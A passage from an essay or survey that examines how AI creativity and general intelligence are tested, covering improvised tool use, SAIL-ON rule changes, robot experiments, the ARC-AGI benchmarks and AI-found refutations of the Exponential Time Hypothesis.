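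GPT-5.2's score is strange because it also wrote the answer key. Qian and colleagues had it list about 157,000 uses for the parts of some 4,000 household objects, then built each task around one of those uses. When GPT-5.2 later attempted the tasks, its answers differed from the key four times out of five. Inventing a problem to fit a solution may be easier than finding the solution afterwards. But the scoring accepts only one part of one object for each task. A language model had checked that nothing else in the scene was clearly better, and it may have missed many answers that would have worked just as well.

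A follow-up, *Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026), used pictures and let models look over a scene and zoom in on objects and their parts before answering. GPT-5.4 inspected fewer than two objects on average and got 19 percent of 333 tasks right. The best model without special training got 24 percent.

The researchers then trained a small model on 868 other tasks, showing it how to inspect a scene systematically and reject tempting wrong answers. Its score rose from 16 to 42 percent. The training tasks and the test shared no objects, so the model had not memorised the answers. But both came from the same list of uses, so it may partly have learned what kind of answer is marked correct. If the model had become more resourceful in general, its score should also rise on tests written by others.

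### What does a language model already know?

A language model may remember that a coin can serve as a screwdriver, just as it may remember unusual uses for a brick. Sarathy and Scheutz's definition requires the problem to lie outside the model's current knowledge, and a problem the model can solve from memory does not seem to meet that requirement.

Nobody can write down Σ for such a model. If Σ includes everything in the training data, hardly any household problem lies outside it. Yet models fail many household problems, so on this reading they fail problems they have the knowledge to solve. If Σ is only what the model retrieves on its first attempt, rewording the question can change Σ, and the same problem may be a MacGyver problem in one conversation and routine in the next. The two datasets illustrate this difficulty, since GPT-4 wrote problems that it then failed to solve and GPT-5.2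 missed answers it had written itself.

Sarathy and Scheutz have the reasonable reply that Σ covers only what the agent is aware of at a given moment. People can fail to use what they know. Most people who are stuck on the circuit puzzle know that metal conducts electricity. On this reading, the tests measure whether a system can find the relevant knowledge when it needs it, which is worth measuring. But this reading makes the formal definition much less attractive, because an examiner can no longer establish in advance that the agent is unable to solve the problem with what it has.

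### Changing the rules during the game

An examiner can regain some of that certainty by inventing the facts the agent will need. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, took this approach in a programme called SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty). The programme counted a situation as novel if it violated an assumption in the agent's model of the world, according to *NovPhy* (2023), which describes a testbed for physical reasoning. The change might affect, for example, the objects, possible actions, rules or goals. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023) explains that some teams built programs to generate such changes, and others built agents to detect, characterise and cope with them.

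One test environment was the board game Monopoly. In *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021), an agent played series of 100 games against three simple programs. During one game in a series, an independent evaluation team changed something about Monopoly and kept the change for the rest of the series.

The agent won 76 percent of its games when nothing changed. The most damaging change cut its win rate to 29 percent, barely above the 25 percent expected for each of four equal players. The best rival system won 43 percent after the same change. Another change raised the agent's win rate to 94 percent, presumably because the new version of the game happened to suit it.

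The agent could keep winning without noticing a change. After one of the changes classed as hard, it scored only 32 percent for detection but won 82 percent of its games. Winning is therefore weak evidence that an agent has understood what happened, so the evaluators were right to score detection separately.

In a MacGyver problem the agent knows too little, whereas in SAIL-ON some of what it knows has become false, so it may have to discard a belief before it can learn anything useful. Sarathy and Scheutz allow for this in their framework but work out only the case where knowledge grows. The main advantage of a mid-game change for testing language models is that a model can't learn from its training text which rule the evaluators will change, although one that has read about many variants of Monopoly will still have a head start.

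### Describing a fix and carrying it out

A robot also can't learn from reading how heavy the crowbar in front of it is. In Tian and colleagues' experiment, people and machines answered in words, and other people judged the answers by reading them, so the person who proposed ironing the pizza didn't have to try it.

Akbulut, Satheesh and colleagues (2026) tested substitute tools on real robots in *Creative Robot Tool Use by Counterfactual Reasoning*. In the first task, an arm that could already pull a puck towards itself with a toy hockey stick had to choose a substitute from crowbars, canes, a selfie stick and other long objects. The second task was to scoop up sweets without the usual spoon. In the third, a four-legged robot needed something to climb on to reach a high shelf. The researchers found out which objects were suitable by having the robots try them.

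The system experiments much as the robot in Cup World does. A model suggests properties that might matter, such as the length of the stick or the angle of its tip. The system then tests altered copies of the familiar tool in a simulator to learn which properties matter and how far they can vary. Finally, it looks for objects on the table within those limits. It picked out 90 percent of the suitable tools for pulling, 40 percent for scooping and 67 percent for reaching. GPT-5.2, choosing from a photograph, picked out 20 percent for pulling and none for scooping or reaching.

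Methods that judged objects by appearance often favoured crowbars that were too heavy for the robot's arm. A crowbar is a sensible suggestion for a strong person, but these methods overlooked the robot's own limits, which Sarathy and Scheutz wanted examiners to take into account. The simulator also misjudged a toy shoe, which bent, and a metal spoon, whose weight was unevenly distributed.

A robot can use newly designed tools instead of relying on the objects it finds. In *VLMgineer* (2025), a model designs a tool for a task the robot can't otherwise do, then improves the tool's shape through repeated trials in a simulator.

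In *A²-VLA*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) show that a model's first idea for using an unfamiliar tool often fails, and that experimenting helps it find a better one. They gave a two-armed robot unfamiliar tools for three tasks: moving a key ring from one peg to another, cutting a portion of sand and putting it in a bowl, and lifting a plate from a rack to a shelf. GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's newest models, worked out which part of each tool to use by trying it in a simulator. With one tool, its early choices missed the key ring and a later one let the ring slide off, before it found a part that held. After such practice, 86 percent of simulated attempts succeeded, compared with 38 percent when GPT-6 Astra couldn't experiment first.

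The results on the real robot, with tools it had not seen before, were much lower:

| How the robot used the unfamiliar tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Trained controller with no advice about the tool | 5% |
| GPT-6 Astra steering the arm directly | 25% |
| Trained controller with GPT-6 Astra's tested advice | 35% |
| Trained controller with advice from people | 47% |

The advice raised the controller's success rate from 5 to 35 percent. But even when people identified the right part of the tool, the robot failed more than half the time, so most of what went wrong had little to do with improvisation. The simulated and real figures are not strictly comparable, because the simulated robot followed a planned path, while the real one used a controller that had learned from demonstrations and did not always follow the advice.

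A written or simulated test may be better than a real robot for judging resourcefulness, because a weak gripper cannot spoil the result. A clumsy machine can still be imaginative, just as someone with both arms in plaster can still think of using the fire hose, and GPT-6 Astra deserves credit for finding the part of the tool that holds the ring. But Bringsjord and Sen were interested in cars that have to get down the hill, and a manufacturer cannot learn from a written test whether a car will manage that.

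## ARC-AGI: puzzles no one has seen before

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzles and games in which the solver has to work out an unfamiliar rule from very little evidence. The designers invent the rules, much as the SAIL-ON evaluators did when they changed Monopoly, so that a model cannot have read the answers in its training text. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, published the first version in 2019 and argued that such puzzles are better evidence of intelligence than victories at chess or video games.

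### Buying skill

Chollet (2019) argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that because nobody is born knowing chess, a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn, and could have learned many other things the same way. A chess program may have no such ability, so its skill is much weaker evidence of intelligence.

Developers can give a machine skill at a task by building in knowledge or by supplying data. If an engineer solves an IQ question and writes the solution as a program, the program will answer correctly, but the engineer did the thinking. Chollet says such a program is no more intelligent than the ink and paper used to write down a proof. With data, a program could store millions of situations from a video game, each with a good move, and handle a new situation by looking up the most similar one. With enough storage, it would play that game superbly but be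 useless at a different one.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how far the tasks went beyond that experience. In simplified form:

intelligence = average over tasks of (skill × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience)

Priors are the relevant knowledge the system starts with, and experience is the new, relevant information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how much the simplest program that works in practice sessions would have to change to work in the test. Suppose two systems both start with priors of 0.1 and reach full skill (1) at a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6. If one needs 0.2 of experience and the other needs 0.8, the first scores 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.2) = 2 and the second scores 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.8), or about 0.67.

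Nobody can calculate the true values in Chollet's formula, because he defines them with Kolmogorov complexity, which no general method can compute. He offers the formula as a guide for research and says that other definitions of intelligence may be equally valid. One speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that our broad everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of it. That seems right. A doctor who recognises a rare disease at once because she has seen it before gets almost no credit under the formula, although most people would call her diagnosis intelligent.

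### A small puzzle

To compare people and machines fairly, Chollet wanted puzzles that assume only what people know from birth or soon after. He took his list from Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology:

- objects hold together, persist, and affect one another by contact;
- some objects are agents that pursue goals;
- small numbers of things can grow, shrink or match;
- space has a basic geometry, including symmetry, rotation, and inside and outside.

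The puzzles contain no words, arrows or pictures of everyday things. Each one shows about three examples, and each example is a pair of coloured grids, an input and an output. The solver then gets a new input and has to choose the size of the output grid and fill in every cell, and a single wrong cell makes the answer wrong.

Here is a miniature puzzle in the same style, where R is a red cell, G is a grey cell and a dot is an empty one:

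```
          Example 1    Example 2    Example 3    Test

Input     . R . .      . . R .      . . . G      G . . .
          . . . .      . . . .      R . . G      G . . R
          . . . .      G G G G      . . . G      G . . .
          G G G G      . . . .      . . . G      G . . .

Output    . . . .      . . . .      . . . G
          . . . .      . . R .      . . R G         ?
          . R . .      G G G G      . . . G
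          G G G G      . . . .      . . . G
```

In the first example the red cell moves down two places, but in the second it moves down only one, so the distance is not fixed. In the third it moves right, which rules out "red falls until it hits grey", a rule that fits the first two. In all three, the red cell moves towards the grey line and stops when it touches it. In the test, the red cell must therefore move left, and the second row of the answer is grey, red, empty, empty. No example shows a red cell moving left, so a solver that had learned only "down" and "right" would fail.

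### Three versions

The first version, now called ARC-AGI-1, had 1,000 puzzles, of which Chollet kept 200 private. Three people with high IQs, working separately, solved every puzzle between them. Machines did badly for years. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that 913 teams entered the first contest in 2020 and that the winner solved about 20 percent. Chollet co-founded the Foundation, which now runs the tests and contests.

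ARC-AGI-2 kept the grids but made the rules more complicated. A puzzle may combine several rules, apply them in sequence, or use a shape as a symbol whose meaning the solver has to infer. More than 400 untrained people tried the puzzles to make sure that each was solvable, though a typical person wouldn't necessarily get all of them right.

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the still grids with games in which the player must work out what the controls do and how to win. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Each game has at least six levels, and the first is easy enough to serve as a tutorial. The score compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people took on their first attempt, so blind trial and error lowers the score but thinking between actions does not. Each game starts as what Sarathy and Scheutz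 call a MacGyver problem, because the agent must learn about its world before it can plan a way to win.

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results that the Foundation released in December 2026, which make nearly all earlier scores out of date. *PotARCin* (2026) describes models as close to the maximum score on ARC-AGI-1. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the launch score for ARC-AGI-3.

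| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
| Time a person needs | About 30 seconds a puzzle | About 5 minutes a puzzle | A few minutes for most games |
| Best early result | About 20% (2020 contest) | 24% (2025 contest) | 0.51% (at launch) |
| Best result by December 2026 | Nearly solved | 91.25% | 81.2% or 100%, depending on the setup |

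The two figures for ARC-AGI-3 depend on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and stores its history. Under the Foundation's standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2 percent. A "provider adapter" also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with a provider adapter and 70.3 percent under the standard harness.

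The cost of attempting ARC-AGI tests varies widely. The 2025 contest winners spent about 20 cents per ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, according to ARC Prize, and the contest rules described on ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* limit entrants to $50 of computing for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each. On the whole ARC-AGI-3 test, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent for about $26,000 with the standard harness at maximum effort, and 99.9 percent for about $19,000 with the adapter, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With the standard harness at medium effort, the score fell to 38.6 percent and the cost rose to about $48,000, because the model made more moves and each move required another call to it.

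Cost is relevant to Chollet's definition of intelligence because the definition is about efficiency, but his formula counts information rather than the computing that dollars measure. A system could learn a rule from one example and still use a great deal of electricity. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, found that systems with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand.

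### How machines solved them

The winner in 2020 searched over programs. This kind of solver combines simple operations, runs each resulting program on the examples and keeps those that reproduce every output. For the miniature puzzle, suppose a program moves the red cell up, down, left, right or towards the grey line, and stops after one cell, after two cells or on contact. Of the 15 possible programs, only "towards the grey line, until contact" fits all three examples. But with 100 possible operations and five steps, there are 10 billion programs, so trying them all soon becomes impractical.

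A cleverer search can still solve a fair number of puzzles at almost no cost. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe AlexNot, a program with no neural network. It evolves candidate programs, selects for those that describe the examples most compactly, and uses detectors for patterns such as objects to narrow the search. It solved 13.33 percent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 each.

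The breakthrough of the 2024 contest was test-time training, in which a neural network trains on a puzzle's own examples before answering. A solver can also rotate the grids to get more valid examples of the puzzle's rule. This method scored 53.5 percent on the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. NVARC, the NVIDIA team that won in 2025, combined it with many artificially generated puzzles.

The third method is long reasoning. The Foundation reported in March 2026 that language models that answer immediately still do poorly even on ARC-AGI-1. OpenAI's o1 and o3 were the first to make real progress by writing out a long chain of intermediate steps. A model that does this can test the rule that red falls, find that the third example contradicts it, and try another.

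The strongest recent systems combine these ideas. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one built from a language model with freely available weights. For ARC-AGI-2, several copies of the model independently write programs and test them on the examples, then another agent inspects their solutions and revises the answers. For ARC-AGI-3, each agent tries a short series of moves to test a guess about the game, then records in a file which rules it has confirmed or rejected. On the contest's public leaderboards, the system scored 87.22 percent on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 percent on ARC-AGI-3. It needed a single graphics processor and nine hours for the games.

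Chollet partly predicted this in 2019. He expected a successful solver to generate and test candidate programs, but he thought researchers would first have to write a special programming language with Core Knowledge built in. Language models did not need one. ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for planning moves.

### Practising for the format

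Keeping puzzles private prevents developers from training a model on the answers, but they can still train it on thousands of similar puzzles. A developer can have a model invent and solve puzzles in the ARC format, check the solutions automatically, and train the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, a supposedly new puzzle will closely resemble something the model has practised. This is a serious failure by the standard Chollet set in 2019, when he wrote that a good test should be impossible to practise for.

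The Foundation believes that it happened with ARC-AGI-1 and 2, whether or not developers intended it. Its evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3. ARC files store colours as numbers, with 3 for green and 6 for magenta. The Foundation gave the model grids of numbers without mentioning ARC or colours, yet the model's reasoning correctly referred to green and magenta. Gemini must have encountered the format often enough to recognise it from the numbers alone, though the test doesn't show that it had seen any private puzzle.

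Practice of this kind lowers a system's intelligence under Chollet's formula, because the formula divides by experience. The ordinary ARC-AGI score counts only correct answers, regardless of experience. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small network trained from scratch in an hour and a half, using only the roughly 1,000 available puzzles and their examples. It solved 44 percent of the public test puzzles. A large language model that solves twice as many after training on much of the internet is more skilful, but Chollet's formula could easily rank it lower. Even the small network had some help because, as Vakde points out, every concept in the test puzzles also appears in the training puzzles.

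For ARC-AGI-3, the Foundation tried to make each game different from existing video games and from its other games. Its designers compared pairs of games by writing programs to solve them. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. The Foundation also concluded that private puzzles should differ in kind from the public ones, so that practising on the public set helps less.

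When comparing scores, it matters whether the games were public or private. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33 percent on the public games but 7.78 percent on the "semi-private" ones, which the Foundation uses to test commercial models. Zeng and colleagues reported a score of about 99 percent that month, but it was on public games. They also used a stronger model to rerun any game that scored below 80 and kept the better score. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 percent is more impressive because it was on semi-private games, although that doesn't rule out practice on similar games.

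A model may also solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle without learning the rule as a reusable skill, and *PotARCin* examines whether this happens. A solver that understood the miniature puzzle could also handle a grey line at the top of a larger grid, but the original test does not test this.

### Seeing and remembering

A machine might score low on these puzzles because it cannot see the grid properly, rather than because it reasons poorly. People notice a grey line at a glance, but a language model may receive the grid as rows of numbers. In a grid 64 cells wide, two cells that touch vertically are then 64 numbers apart.

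Chollet's design partly answers this. The games wait for the player to move, so quick reactions don't matter, and the controls are simple. He also counts the ability to divide a scene into objects among the priors that the test assumes, and accepts that a system without it is at a disadvantage. That position is consistent, but it means a low score alone can't show whether a system lacks reasoning or just can't pick out the objects. Researchers could test this directly by giving a model an accurate list of the objects in each frame and measuring how much its score improves. Zeng and colleagues' system treats identifying the objects and discovering how they behave as separate problems, but its overall score doesn't show which one limited the models.

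Memory better explains the low scores of recent models. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI objected that the official harness discarded its model's reasoning between moves. Preserving the reasoning and condensing the history tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level under the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with the two settings. The settings did not improve the model's vision, so it must already have been able to read that board well enough. The same applies to GPT-6 Astra, whose score rose from 62.7 to 99.9 percent with better memory.

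The Foundation has a good reason to keep the standard harness, which treats every company's model alike. But that harness discards most of a model's notes as the model works, so anyone who wants to know what the model can do should look at the other figure too.

### What a solved version shows

In 2019, Chollet thought that if a machine could solve ARC at a human level, people would be able to teach it a wide range of tasks from a handful of demonstrations, and it could handle much the same problems as a human mind. He called this highly speculative and compared it to the psychologist Allen Newell's hope in 1973 that progress in computer chess would lead to progress in general mental abilities. He warned that shortcuts might turn up, and nobody had yet shown that ARC scores predicted anything outside the test.

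The Foundation now makes the more modest claim that the series measures the "residual gap" between current AI and a system that can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When machines solve one version, the gap has narrowed and the designers look for what remains. On this view, a low score shows that a gap exists, but a high score doesn't rule one out. The results support this caution, since models that had nearly mastered ARC-AGI-1 scored below 1 percent on ARC-AGI-3.

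This claim is easier to defend but harder to refute, because however well machines do, the designers can say that the remaining gap lies elsewhere. They committed to a clear standard for each version in advance, so the charge that they change the test to suit the results is less serious. Still, how long the series lasts will depend on how inventive the designers are as well as on how well machines perform.

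*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that the tests may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle instead of general intelligence. The Foundation's best reply is that ARC-AGI-1 detected the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024, shortly before such models became useful for programming. But these models improved at many things at about the same time, so the timing is weak evidence that the puzzles measure the ability that made them useful.

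A computer scores ARC-AGI by comparing the answer with the correct grid or checking whether the player has won. The score therefore doesn't depend on whether judges like machine art or agree about what is surprising, which is a problem for nearly every creativity test. Chollet had criticised the Turing Test for relying on unreliable human judges.

The drawback is that ARC-AGI does not measure originality. Each grid puzzle has one intended answer, so a solver who continues the pattern in an unexpected way gets it wrong. Working out the rule may be P-creative, since the idea can be new to the solver, but the designer always had it first. The games allow more freedom, because a player can win by a route the designer never considered, but an inventive route scores higher only if it is shorter.

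The Foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas, not just known ones. Faisal reports that the organisers call this missing ability the "invention gap". Measuring it will be hard without giving up automatic marking. If each task has one intended answer, its designer has already had the idea. Somebody has to judge the answers if many can count, unless a computer can check a solution that nobody has found yet.

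## Open problems in mathematics and science as tests

ARC-AGI's designers want tasks that require a new idea but that a computer can mark, and mathematics already has thousands of them. No model can have memorised the answer to a problem that nobody has solved. Finding a proof may take genius, but checking one is mostly routine work that software can do. Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so persuasive writing can't make up for a faulty step.

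People still have to check that a problem listed as open has not already been solved. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that a model had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the list of these problems, pointed out that the model had found solutions already in print. In May 2026 Bloom helped verify a genuine result, an AI's disproof of a conjecture Erdős had made in 1946. People also have to check that the theorem typed into Lean is the intended one, because Lean only checks the theorem as typed.

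### Discovery as the standard

In 2016 the systems biologist Hiroaki Kitano proposed what he later called the Nobel Turing Challenge. The goal is to build, by 2050, an AI system that makes Nobel-worthy discoveries largely on its own. The name includes Turing because Kitano also asks whether anyone could tell such a system from a top human scientist. He suggested that a machine might work through all the possible hypotheses in a field, while a human scientist has to rely on a talent for picking the right one.

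Winning a Nobel Prize is an awkward test of machine intelligence because nearly all intelligent people fail it, the committees often wait decades to recognize work, and the prize goes to people. In 2024, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared half of the chemistry prize for AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. This fits Lovelace's view that a machine's designers deserve the credit for what it produces.

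Hassabis has suggested training a model only on what people knew before 1915 and seeing whether it comes up with general relativity, as Einstein did that year. Examiners already know the right answer, so they could mark the attempt at once, without a committee. They would have to keep all later texts out of the training data, including modern introductions to old papers. They would also have to word the question carefully. Asking for a theory in which gravity is the curvature of spacetime would reveal the central idea, and even asking for a new theory of gravity would be a large hint.

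In a 2015 chapter, *Theorem: General Intelligence Entails Creativity, Assuming…*, Bringsjord sketched a proof that a generally intelligent agent must have a logical and mathematical kind of creativity. The proof depends heavily on the assumption that, roughly, the agent knows the theory of adding and multiplying whole numbers well enough to settle questions about it. Church and Turing showed in 1936 that no mechanical procedure settles all such questions, so the agent needs more than mechanical procedures.

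The argument depends on how many questions the agent must be able to settle. Requiring all of them would mean that no human mathematician is known to qualify as generally intelligent. An ordinary proof-search program can settle a good number of them, so if that is enough, the theorem no longer shows that intelligence requires more than search.

A more practical test uses very hard problems that have already been solved. FrontierMath, from the research organisation Epoch AI, consists of unpublished problems by professional mathematicians, with answers that software can check. When its hardest level, Tier 4, appeared in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 percent. QbitAI's article *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reported that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared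 the tier saturated. But because someone already knew the answer to each problem, even a perfect score would be evidence of P-creativity at most. To test for H-creativity, examiners need problems they cannot solve themselves.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, models at OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the puzzle of whether a group of on-off switches can be set to satisfy every rule in a list. Each rule names up to three switches and a position for each, and at least one of them must be in its named position. Engineers can turn many problems in chip design and scheduling into puzzles of this form.

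With n switches there are 2ⁿ settings. The best methods need only about 1.31ⁿ steps, or roughly 500 billion instead of 10³⁰ for 100 switches. Researchers had gradually lowered the base, now about 1.31, but in 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi conjectured that this progress has a limit. Their exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is that, for some constant c greater than 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. Nobody could prove it, but Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) estimate in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that hundreds, if not thousands, of published results relied on it. Most of these results were lower bounds, which are limits on how fast any algorithm can solve a given problem.

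Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist who shares a blog with his colleague Bill Gasarch, gives the new running time in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). For some constant C, it is roughly

2^(C · n · log log n / √(log n))

The factor that multiplies n in the exponent now shrinks towards zero as n grows, so it eventually falls below any c that could appear in ETH. But it shrinks extremely slowly. If we ignore C and use base-2 logarithms, the factor is about 0.66 for 2¹⁰⁰ switches and still about 0.13 for 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ switches.

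### How the algorithm works

Anthropic's algorithm counts all the settings that satisfy a formula, which is harder than finding out whether there are any. For example, a formula might have three switches and require that x or y is on, y or z is on, and z or x is on. Each rule has a table with a 1 for each pair of values that satisfies it and a 0 for the pair that doesn't. Multiplying the three matching entries for each of the eight settings and adding the products gives 4. This is the number of solutions, because each product is 1 if all three rules hold and 0 otherwise.

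A large formula becomes a similar sum over K tables, in which every two tables share a string of bits. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calls this a clique sum. Adding it up directly is no better than trying every setting, so the algorithm attacks the links between the tables. Suppose two tables hold their own copies, x and x′, of the same bit. Only terms in which the copies agree should count, so we multiply each term by a test that equals 1 if they agree and 0 if they don't. For bits with the values 0 and 1, the test can take this form:

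½ + ½ · (−1)^x · (−1)^x′

In each half of this expression, x and x′ are in separate factors, so a program can work on one table without waiting for the other. The algorithm uses similar but more elaborate identities to rewrite the tests on a whole set of links as an exact sum of terms, some of them negative. Each term takes little computation when evaluated in its own order. The algorithm then merges groups of tables into larger tables and repeats the procedure on the result.

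Each level of this procedure squares the number of tables, K, and in the version that Majdoddin analyses it also divides the exponent by √2. Two levels, which take K from 16 to 256 to 65,536, therefore halve the exponent while the base-2 logarithm of K quadruples from 4 to 16. The exponent thus shrinks in proportion to 1/√(log K), which produces the square root in the running time. The extra log log n arises because the algorithm must first break up formulas with a great many rules into sparser ones.

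The provenance statement for Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) dates the discovery to October 16. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm "with 14M output tokens and no human input", or perhaps ten million words. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. A person presumably chose the problem, which people had formulated 27 years earlier.

OpenAI asked Ryan Williams of MIT to lead the effort to understand and release its proof, and he recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi, who had proposed the conjecture it addressed. *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026) reports that Impagliazzo found the first version impossible to read, so the team prepared a clearer one before the release.

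### Boden's criteria applied to the proof

Boden defines a creative idea as one that is new, surprising and valuable. The algorithm was new in the historical sense, as nobody had published one nearly so fast. Majdoddin's analysis bears on whether the model had only repackaged older techniques. He compared the method with the two standard ways of computing such sums. It offers no advantage over them with three tables or fewer, but with four it does better than either ever could, assuming that two recent preprints on matrix multiplication are right.

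Some of the mathematics was already known. Anthropic's reference list includes three works on the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system that few people would think to apply to a puzzle with switches. Combining such distant areas of mathematics looks like combinational creativity.

The result also surprised people who knew the subject well. Brunner and colleagues call the two refutations perhaps the biggest bombshells among the year's AI results in theoretical computer science. Two years earlier, Gasarch had written notes on why theorists believe such conjectures, which he published in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). One reason he gave was that many people had looked for a faster algorithm and failed, though he noted that this is not mathematical evidence. This surprise means more than Turing's at his own hasty calculations, because a whole field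 had thought about the problem for decades. By then people were less surprised that the author was a machine. When students told Aaronson about OpenAI's refutation, he wrote in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category* (2026) that "the endless buffet continues".

The dispute is over the algorithm's value. It has no practical use as software. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's version tries every setting on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses (the mathematical names for switches and rules). The observable universe has only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. Majdoddin found that even in a favourable case, and after his improvements, Anthropic's version would not beat existing methods on inputs with fewer than about 2⁴²⁰ clauses.

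Its value to theory is much greater, since it shows that something mathematicians took for granted is false. But Brunner and colleagues argue that surprisingly little of the field has to change. The new algorithms don't contradict a weaker conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. If theorists rely on that instead, many of the old lower bounds survive with slightly smaller exponents. For planar 3-SAT, for example, ETH ruled out any algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than √n. The Satisfiability Hypothesis still rules out an exponent of n^0.49, or n to any other fixed power below one half.

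This affects whether the discovery counts as transformational. Theorists had to give up an assumption, but they could replace it with an older, weaker one and keep most of the existing theory. The discovery may be most like a chemist learning that a measured constant was wrong, which is a much smaller change than Kekulé's proposal that benzene is a ring.

### The Lovelace Test's conditions

The model clearly produced an output. The Lovelace Test also requires that the model can repeat the process and that its designers cannot explain the result.

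Two models at rival companies reached the same result in the same month, so a hardware fluke can't explain it. If repeatability also means producing other work of the same quality, the evidence from 2026 is strong. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) describes the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released on October 6, which solve 372 open problems. They include a proof of the unique games conjecture, a central question about how well algorithms can approximate hard problems, and a way to multiply n-by-n matrices in about n^2.25 steps. In November both companies proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. OpenAI then proved that 2.25 is the best possible exponent for matrix multiplication. Gasarch had thought 2.25 might be optimal, but he writes in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that it never occurred to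 him that anyone would prove it.

People can now explain why the algorithm that refutes ETH works. Two researchers posted simpler proofs within days, and a month later Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had an elementary one of 18 pages, according to Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. But the Lovelace Test depends on whether the designers can explain how the machine produced the algorithm, which a correct proof may not show. A correct proof can even leave a reader with no idea why the theorem is true. Fortnow recalls in Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026) that as a student he checked every step of a famous proof but "had nothing" when his adviser asked for the intuition behind it.

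Under the lenient standard that Bringsjord applied to the theorem prover OTTER, it is enough to explain that a trained network wrote out ideas until one worked, so the model fails. A stricter standard would also require an explanation of why the model arrived at signed sums when people had not in 27 years of trying. Nobody seems to have published one, so the model passes by that standard.

Unlike AlphaGo, the model left millions of words of written reasoning. With enough patience, Anthropic's staff could trace which ideas it tried and why it dropped them, as historians do with a mathematician's notebooks. That would be a better explanation than a printout of multiplications, but it wouldn't show why a good idea turned up when it did. A model's written reasoning also isn't always a faithful record of the computation that produced it.

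### Research without a proof checker

In most of science, ideas can't be checked by running Lean, so researchers usually rely on expert opinion instead. Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto used it in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024) to compare ideas from people and a language model. They asked 49 researchers in language processing to each write up a new project idea, and had the model write ideas on the same topics. They put all the proposals into a uniform style to hide who had written them, and 79 researchers reviewed them blind. On a scale from 1 to 10, the model's ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ones 4.84. Reviewers rated the model's ideas slightly less feasible, but that difference was too small to be reliable.

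The comparison was somewhat unfair to the humans. Most of them thought of their idea on the spot and typically rated it about average among their own ideas. The model generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, and a ranking program picked the best. Only about 200 of each 4,000 were distinct, the same repetitiveness found in models' metaphors. The reviewers also agreed with one another only slightly more often than they would have by chance.

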